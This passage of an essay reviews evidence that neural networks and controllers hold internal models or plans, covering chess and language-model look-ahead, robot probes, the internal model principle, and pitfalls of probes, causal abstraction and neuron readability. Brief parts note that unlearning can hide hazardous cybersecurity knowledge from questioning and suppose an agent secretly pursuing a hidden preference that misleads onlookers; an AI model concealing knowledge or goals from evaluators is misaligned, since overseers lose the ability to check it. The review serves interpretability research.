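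Unlike Sokoban, chess has an opponent, which brings it closer to the thermostat that has to hold its temperature against a hostile civilisation. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network also plays well without the search, choosing a move from a single pass through its 15 layers.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network represents later moves. The researchers took a puzzle with one winning line and made a slightly altered version of it. They copied activations from the altered version into the original, one square at a time, a method called *activation patching*. Patching the square where the player's second move would land (the third move of the line, counting the opponent's reply) made the network much less likely to choose the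 right first move. Patching most other squares had far less effect. The network's choice of first move therefore depends on information stored at the square where a later move would land.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the fifth and seventh moves of a line. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two good lines of play. Corrupting the squares that belonged to one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to consider more than one line.

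These results support the claim that the network encodes a plan reaching a few moves ahead, but they don't show where it stores the rules of chess. They come from puzzles in which the best moves for both sides are clear, so they also don't show how the network handles quiet positions in which a win may be forty moves away.

The network doesn't always use what it has computed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) translated the activations at each layer into a choice of move, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. In these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

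Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the late layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safer play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An engineer who found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong move in all of them.

### Words chosen in advance

A language model that writes a rhyme has to steer towards a word it hasn't reached yet. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the rhyming word before it writes the line and uses it to shape the words that lead up to it. In one example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model prepares to end the second with "rabbit". When researchers changed the represented word, the words leading up to it changed too.

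In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word has two causal effects. The representation must make the model write that word later, and it must also make the model choose earlier words that fit it. They argue that being able to decode the future word isn't enough, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output but doesn't need a plan.

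One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for internal features that represent the planned noun. Switching these features off made successful models less likely to write "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", which the models tend to write anyway. When they amplified the features but kept the network's other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. The planned noun therefore influences the article largely through intermediate steps.

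In rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified the rhyme early, but seldom used it to prepare the rest of the line. Longer plans may be more common in the leading models of 2026, which are much larger. In these experiments, the planned word is at most a line away, and nothing interferes with the text before the model reaches it. The results are evidence that a model can plan its own output a short way ahead, but not that it models anything outside that output.

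### Robots that anticipate

*AdaPolicy* (2026) trained probes to predict a moving object's position up to 48 steps ahead from the activations of a robot policy that stacks blocks. The researchers removed the stretches in which the object stood still, since a probe could have predicted those by copying the object's current position. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes similar probes for the memory of a drone controller. They measure how much information about the distances to intruding aircraft, and about past and future states of the surroundings, remains in memory after something else has temporarily taken control.

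Decoding of this kind can show that the activations encode a variable, but showing that the robot or drone uses it requires an intervention. A future position may also be easy to predict from the current position and the robot's next few actions, in which case the activations need not encode any dynamics.

### Controllers under steady and periodic disturbances

The internal model principle makes a more specific prediction than any of these studies tested. A trained controller that robustly removes the error should contain an integrator if the disturbances are constant, and an oscillator if they oscillate.

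Researchers could test this directly by training a recurrent network to hold the heated room at its target temperature, with only the error as input, while varying the radiator's strength and the constant heat from the computers. Once the room had settled, they would hold the error input at zero. A network with an integrator would then keep the valve where it was, whatever its position.

If the heat rose and fell every 75 minutes during training, the network's commands should keep oscillating with that period even without input. A network trained on 50-minute swings should oscillate faster. Very little work of this kind seems to exist, and apparently nobody has tested whether trained controllers contain an oscillator of the predicted frequency.

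Engineers have instead tended to build the integrator in. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) explains that most reinforcement-learning methods favour networks without memory. Like proportional feedback, such controllers can leave a lasting error, so the paper adds an integral term to the agent's output. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, treat a PID controller as a small recurrent network. Its memory, fixed before training, holds the running total of the error (the integrator) and the latest error. Training adjusts only three weights, finding the best values for a simple one-step cost.

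Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also prove that a standard LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, can't reproduce an integrator exactly for all time. The LSTM's output has a fixed maximum, but an integrator's total grows without limit if the error stays constant. This matters less for a working controller, because the error soon disappears and the total stops growing. In the heated room, for example, *z* only had to reach 0.04.

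The numbers stored in a standard LSTM also tend to leak, because the gates protecting them never open or close completely. Researchers should therefore look for a memory that fades very slowly. For a network that takes one step a minute, a leak of 1% an hour would mean multiplying the stored number by about 0.9998 at each step.

Some trained controllers encode the disturbance. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a small drone with a recurrent network that summarises its recent states and actions. The summaries clustered by wind direction and strength, although the training data contained no wind labels. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made the drone hover less well.

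The steered variable here is the drone's own position, which is very close to the controller, and the method coped with both small and large disturbances. But the designers included this network to capture hidden dynamics. The clusters also don't show whether the summary would stay constant without new input, as an integrator's state would.

Other evidence is only behavioural. In *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023), recurrent controllers that also received their past actions as input could perform better under changing disturbances. The advantage carried over to a simulated rover whose wheels slipped by different amounts. Success in such tasks suggests that the controllers' memory tracks something about the disturbance, but the researchers inferred this from performance.

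The study closest to a direct test is *A2* (Lu and Liu, 2019), which examined a recurrent controller for an underwater platform. The platform has to stay near a fixed point while forces push it back and forth along three axes. Each force is a sine wave with a random amplitude, period and phase. The controller receives the platform's position and velocity but can't measure the forces.

Lu and Liu reduced the network's activations to a limited set of discrete states, which lowered performance by about 12%. They kept only the states that occurred in at least 17 of 20 test runs. This left a starting state and five others, each of which commanded full thrust in some combination of directions. In 14 of the runs, the network settled into a repeating cycle of these states, in step with the forces.

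An oscillator would produce such a cycle, but three features of the experiment weaken the conclusion that the network contains one. Each run lasted ten seconds and the forces had periods of four to eight seconds, so a run covered at most two and a half swings. The platform was also moving back and forth, so its sensors could have driven the cycle, much as a sensor drove the register in the three-shift building. Lu and Liu didn't cut off the input to see whether the cycle continued. Finally, the forces were 30% to 50% stronger than the thrusters, so perfect regulation was impossible and the theorem doesn't apply to the task.

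The network's design also made this result more likely. The earlier paper *DOB-Net* (2019) explains that its network combines a controller with a part modelled on a conventional disturbance observer, a device that estimates unknown forces. So even a clear oscillator in this network would be weak evidence that training produces one without such a design.

An oscillation can have other causes. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) reports that networks trained to control an arm developed stable rotating patterns of activity after about 2,000 training episodes. The researchers didn't link these patterns to the frequency of any disturbance.

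Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a recurrent controller's memory tracks how the expected future cost would change if the state changed slightly. On this view, a heating unit would store how much one extra degree now would change the future cost, rather than the disturbance, which is the heat the computers give off. Leeftink and colleagues found that training a network's memory towards this quantity improved the control of simulated walking robots. This result shows that such a memory is useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary training always produces one.

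### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also perform very well without any sign of a coherent model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

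Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how the planets move. They retrained it on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. A network that represents orbits using these quantities should also generalise using them, but this one often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

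They also retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was the cosine of a cosine of a single mass and did not include distance. The same program recovered the correct law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

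Part of this test may be unfair to the network. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the comparison model was given. That mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star, so even a physicist could hardly work it out from the orbit. But this can't explain why the network also failed to reproduce how the force changes with distance along a single orbit.

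Similar tests on simpler worlds gave similar results. One world was a line of five positions along which a marker moves left or right. Every network's top predictions were always legal moves, yet one of the networks, a transformer, scored only 0.48 for giving the same answer to sequences that end in the same position. (On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.)

The researchers retrained an Othello network to output the whole board. Its boards often had mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the true board. The network seemed to have kept the distinctions it needed to predict legal moves and blurred others. This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello result, because a network can use an encoded board for its original task without relying on it when it learns a new one.

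The orbit network predicts the planets' motion but doesn't influence it, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that good control requires a model. It only had to learn to predict where the planets will be next. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives no reason to expect it to have learned more, because the theorem derives an accurate model from success at a wide range of goals. A controller that had to move a spacecraft between arbitrary orbits would face a much wider range of goals, and Vafa and colleagues' method could test what it had learned.

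## How a search for a model can mislead

Probes and interventions can seem to reveal a model that a network doesn't have or doesn't use, and they can miss one that it relies on.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). The correct closing bracket always matches the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could estimate from the activations how many brackets were open at each point (the depth). In the harder versions of the task, these estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Yet when the researchers erased the part of the activations that the probe relied on, the networks' accuracy didn't fall.

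The networks depended instead on *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer fetches information from earlier positions. Blocking access to the one matching bracket lowered the share of correct answers by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random position lowered it by only 1.4. Someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the networks choose a closing bracket by counting the open ones.

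Even so, the network may use the depth information. In further interventions, Sharma and colleagues found that it helps determine which earlier bracket the network looks up. Erasing a variable in one place therefore doesn't prove that the network never uses it.

Probes for plans have a similar weakness. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that information about the future may just be anticipation, or may be useful for the present prediction, rather than part of a plan. For example, a language model writing about a storm at sea needs to represent the storm to choose its next word. A probe could use that representation to predict a shipwreck, even if the model has planned nothing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work that removed the information a probe had found and then measured the network's behaviour. The probe's accuracy didn't necessarily match how much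 the network's task depended on that information.

### Probes that compute the answer themselves

A flexible probe can also learn to compute a variable that the network never computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training a probe to predict the labels from a language network's activations. The network can't have learned random labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them.

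A flexible probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and only 71.2% on the random labels, so its success is better evidence about the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random-label tasks are too unlike language, because a list of the training words and their labels would solve them.

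Richens and colleagues add that when researchers fit a probe to a known variable, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Comparing the network with an untrained one helps show which. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that probes, and even causal methods, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

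### Maps that fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that *causal abstraction* can fail badly. In this causal method, a researcher proposes an algorithm and tries to match its steps to a network's activations.

The text "Anna and Ben met at the bar. Ben gave the book to" should continue with "Anna". One algorithm for this works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. The researcher trains an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's intermediate result. To test the map, the researcher replaces those numbers with the ones from a run on another text, in which the first person named is the giver. The map then converts the list back into activations, and the network finishes its computation.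 If the map is right, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben".

Sutter and colleagues prove that if a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some map passes every such test. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all information about the input, and that every layer has some activations leading to each possible output. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The map passes because it can itself identify the input from the activations, look up the algorithm's intermediate result and, after the swap, produce activations that lead to the required answer.

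Their experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. In Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, flexible maps passed all the tests on the name task when the weights were still random. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. On a simpler yes-or-no task, flexible maps passed more than 80% of the tests in a small random network.

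Linear maps were more informative. On the name task, their scores rose roughly in step with the largest model's own ability but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of a task. Testing on new cases also helped, because the flexible map failed on texts with names that hadn't appeared in its training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principle for doing so.

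### The charge of circularity

Researchers often conclude that an agent has a model because its behaviour changes appropriately when they edit its encoded state. Richens and colleagues object that requiring such consistent responses amounts to assuming that the agent copes with interventions. By the theorem of Richens and Everitt, any agent that does so already has a causal model, so the argument may be circular.

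Researchers can test for a consistent response without assuming it, so the objection is too strong. If an engineer lowers the outdoor temperature encoded in a heating unit, the valve may open further, stay where it is or close. Such tests do sometimes fail, as many edits to the Sokoban agent's plans for boxes did.

Passing the test also requires much less than the theorem assumes. Richens and Everitt consider agents that do well under every mixture of local interventions on the environment, while the engineer edits one stored number a few times. A unit that looks up the stored temperature on a printed card would pass, although it contains nothing about how cold weather cools a room. A successful edit therefore shows that the unit uses an encoded variable, but not that it has a causal model.

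The reasoning becomes circular if the researcher uses the expected response to decide which activations encode the temperature. The alignment maps are an extreme case, since training adjusts them until the swaps have the desired effect. The reasoning is also circular if the researcher dismisses every failed edit as badly made. To avoid this, the researcher can use data from one set of days to find the activations that encode the temperature, write down how far the valve should move after edits on other days, and only then make those edits.

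### Variables that a search can miss

Searching one unit at a time can miss a variable that many units share. Suppose that each of 10,000 units carries the outdoor temperature mixed with its own unrelated signal, whose variance is 100 times that of the temperature. Any single unit accounts for only 1% of the variation in the temperature, but the average of all the units accounts for 99%. Switching off one unit hardly changes the average, so intervening on single units would miss the variable too.

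A linear probe would find that average, but it can miss variables stored in other ways. Suppose a network stores a number *s* that is +1 or −1 at random each day, and also stores *s* times the difference between today's temperature and the yearly average. A linear probe that reads both numbers does no better than guessing the yearly average every day, but multiplying them recovers the difference exactly. Researchers who allow only linear maps, to guard against the problem that Sutter and colleagues found, would miss the temperature difference.

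Probes can also recover little from activations that strongly affect behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count from those positions accurately, but replacing the activations did not change the answer. The paper concludes that researchers need both probes and interventions such as replacing activations. An intervention can show that a position influences the answer, but not whether it carries the count or only passes on some intermediate signal.

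The result of a search can also depend on when it is done. A heating unit could store the day's raw readings and calculate how fast the room loses heat only when an order arrives. A simple probe for the rate of heat loss would find nothing before then. Flint's entangled program is a more extreme case, because it never stores its beliefs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined training methods meant to make a language model forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone who only asked the model questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

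An agent may also keep its model outside the network. For example, an AI agent could plan a building's heating by running a simulation program. The network only has to be able to start the program and read the results. The simulation is a separate model in Wentworth's sense, and probably much easier to interpret than activations, but a search of the network would miss it. Researchers who study such an agent need to examine its files, notes and tools as well as the network.

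### An oscillator in other coordinates

The linear internal model principle shows how a precise prediction can still fail to pick out any particular unit. The controller that removes a 75-minute swing in the computers' heat had the oscillator

*z*₁*′* = 5*z*₂,  *z*₂*′* = −5*z*₁ + *x*,  *u* = −9*x* − 25*z*₂

With a radiator of strength *b* = 1, *z*₂ settles at exactly 1/25 of the disturbance, so an engineer could reasonably label it "disturbance". Now suppose a trained network stores two mixtures of these numbers instead:

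*v*₁ = 3*z*₁ + *z*₂,  *v*₂ = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂

The mixing is invertible, since *z*₁ = *v*₁ − *v*₂ and *z*₂ = 3*v*₂ − 2*v*₁. Substituting these into the controller's equations gives

*v*₁*′* = −35*v*₁ + 50*v*₂ + *x*
*v*₂*′* = −25*v*₁ + 35*v*₂ + *x*
*u* = −9*x* + 50*v*₁ − 75*v*₂

This network sends exactly the same commands to the valve as the original controller when both start from matching values. But neither number follows the disturbance closely any more. Once the room has settled, *v*₁ accounts for 10% of the variation in the heat and *v*₂ for 20%. In a larger network, each unit could also carry many other signals and account for far less of that variation.

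The *eigenvalues* stay the same. These are numbers, calculated from the weights that connect the stored variables, that determine how fast a linear system grows, decays or oscillates when it receives no input. For two variables, they solve

λ² − (*p* + *s*)λ + (*ps* − *qr*) = 0

where *p* and *q* are the weights in the first equation and *r* and *s* those in the second. In the original controller, *p* = *s* = 0, *q* = 5 and *r* = −5, so λ² = −25. In the network, *p* + *s* = −35 + 35 = 0, and *ps* − *qr* = −1,225 + 1,250 = 25, so again λ² = −25. Both pairs of eigenvalues are ±5*i*, which means a steady swing at 5 radians per hour, or one every 75 minutes.

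This holds for every invertible linear mixing. A mixing *T* changes the weight matrix *A* to *TAT*⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The linear principle therefore predicts a property of the controller's dynamics that mixing leaves unchanged, but it doesn't predict that any unit will be one an engineer could label. Nayebi's result doesn't predict this either, because it shows that capable agents' memories agree only up to an invertible recoding.

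To find the invariant, researchers can disconnect the controller from the room and hold its error input at zero, as in the earlier test for recurrent networks. They can also calculate the eigenvalues from the weights. In a network that updates once a minute, the relevant eigenvalues have size 1 and an angle of about 4.8 degrees, the part of a full turn that the swing covers in a minute. A smooth nonlinear network has such eigenvalues around each resting point, and smooth recodings don't change them.

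An engineer can also detect the oscillator without looking inside the controller. If the engineer feeds the disconnected controller a false error that swings by 0.1 degrees every 75 minutes, the swing of the valve command grows by about 1.25 units every hour. In a stable linear controller without an oscillator at that frequency, the swing would level off.

### Claims that neurons are readable

Units with clear labels may be more common than researchers thought. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into each neuron, a single unit of the network, because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. Many therefore trained a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse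 autoencoder features.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how strongly a neuron must fire to count and on what counts as one job.

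In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could also distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

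*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

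*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A computation can therefore be hard to follow even when its parts are readable.

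These findings make researchers less likely to overlook a concept because no neuron stands for it. They help less with finding dynamics. Even a perfect description of when *v*₁ and *v*₂ are high would not include the 75-minute period, which comes from the weights between them. Readable neurons can help researchers interpret weights, as the Sokoban agent's plan channels did.

The results also come from language models reading text, where the concepts are words, topics and facts. They don't show that an agent's neurons represent a distant variable that the agent can influence only through a long chain of events.

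### What to look for

The table lists what a researcher could check on the basis of each main result.

| Result | What to check |
|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem of 1970 | Whether the response is a function of the system's state |
| Wentworth's version with a later task | Whether a stored summary differs exactly when the observations imply different probabilities |
| Touchette–Lloyd bound | How many bits the action carries about the present state |
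| Linear internal model principle | Whether the disconnected controller has the exosystem's eigenvalues, with enough copies for the changes it tolerates |
| Wonham's principle for arbitrary systems | Whether the controller's states, while on target, follow one another as the exosystem's do |
| Theorem of Virgo and colleagues | No particular structure, since every good regulator has a consistent reading |
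| Theorem of Richens and colleagues | The points at which the agent's choices switch from one bet to another |
| Memory theorem of Nayebi | Whether memory differs between histories that call for different bets |

None of these checks would identify a separate model, but the theorems can help researchers interpret a failed search. Suppose a linear controller receives only the error as input and brings it exactly to zero in every slightly altered version of a plant. If a researcher finds none of the exosystem's eigenvalues in the controller, the search must have missed them. If the error becomes small but not zero, the controller may have no oscillator.

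### From a model to a goal

Finding a model in a system would not by itself show what the system is steering towards. A planner could use the same simulation of a building to keep the top-floor room at 20 °C or to freeze the building's pipes.

Richens and colleagues say that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can be used to work out the third. Working out the goal from the other two is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and it usually takes more than one environment. Suppose a researcher knows that a room warms by three degrees an hour and sees a heating unit open the valve at five o'clock, when the room is at 14 °C. If the unit always starts as late as it can, its goal might be 17 °C by six, 20 °C by seven or 23 °C by eight. In a room that warms by only two degrees an hour, the same three goals would make it start at 4:30, 4:00 or 3:30, so observing it there too would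 show which goal it has.

The algorithm that extracts a model from an agent's choices needs to know the agent's goal. Suppose opening the valve warms a cold room half the time, and an agent receives the either-or orders with 25 trials. If the agent secretly prefers to keep the valve shut in the first hour, it might switch at 20 successes instead of 12 or 13. An onlooker who assumed it was following the orders would then estimate the probability as 0.8 instead of 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because it would fail many of the orders, but the onlooker would have to measure its failures to know that.

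An engineer can find the target of a unit that has an integrator, though not from the internal model alone. A unit that holds a room at 20 °C and one that holds it at 14 °C have the same integrator, with an eigenvalue of zero. They differ in the comparison that produces the integrator's input. To find a unit's target, the engineer can feed it different false temperatures until its stored total stops changing. The reading at which this happens is the target.
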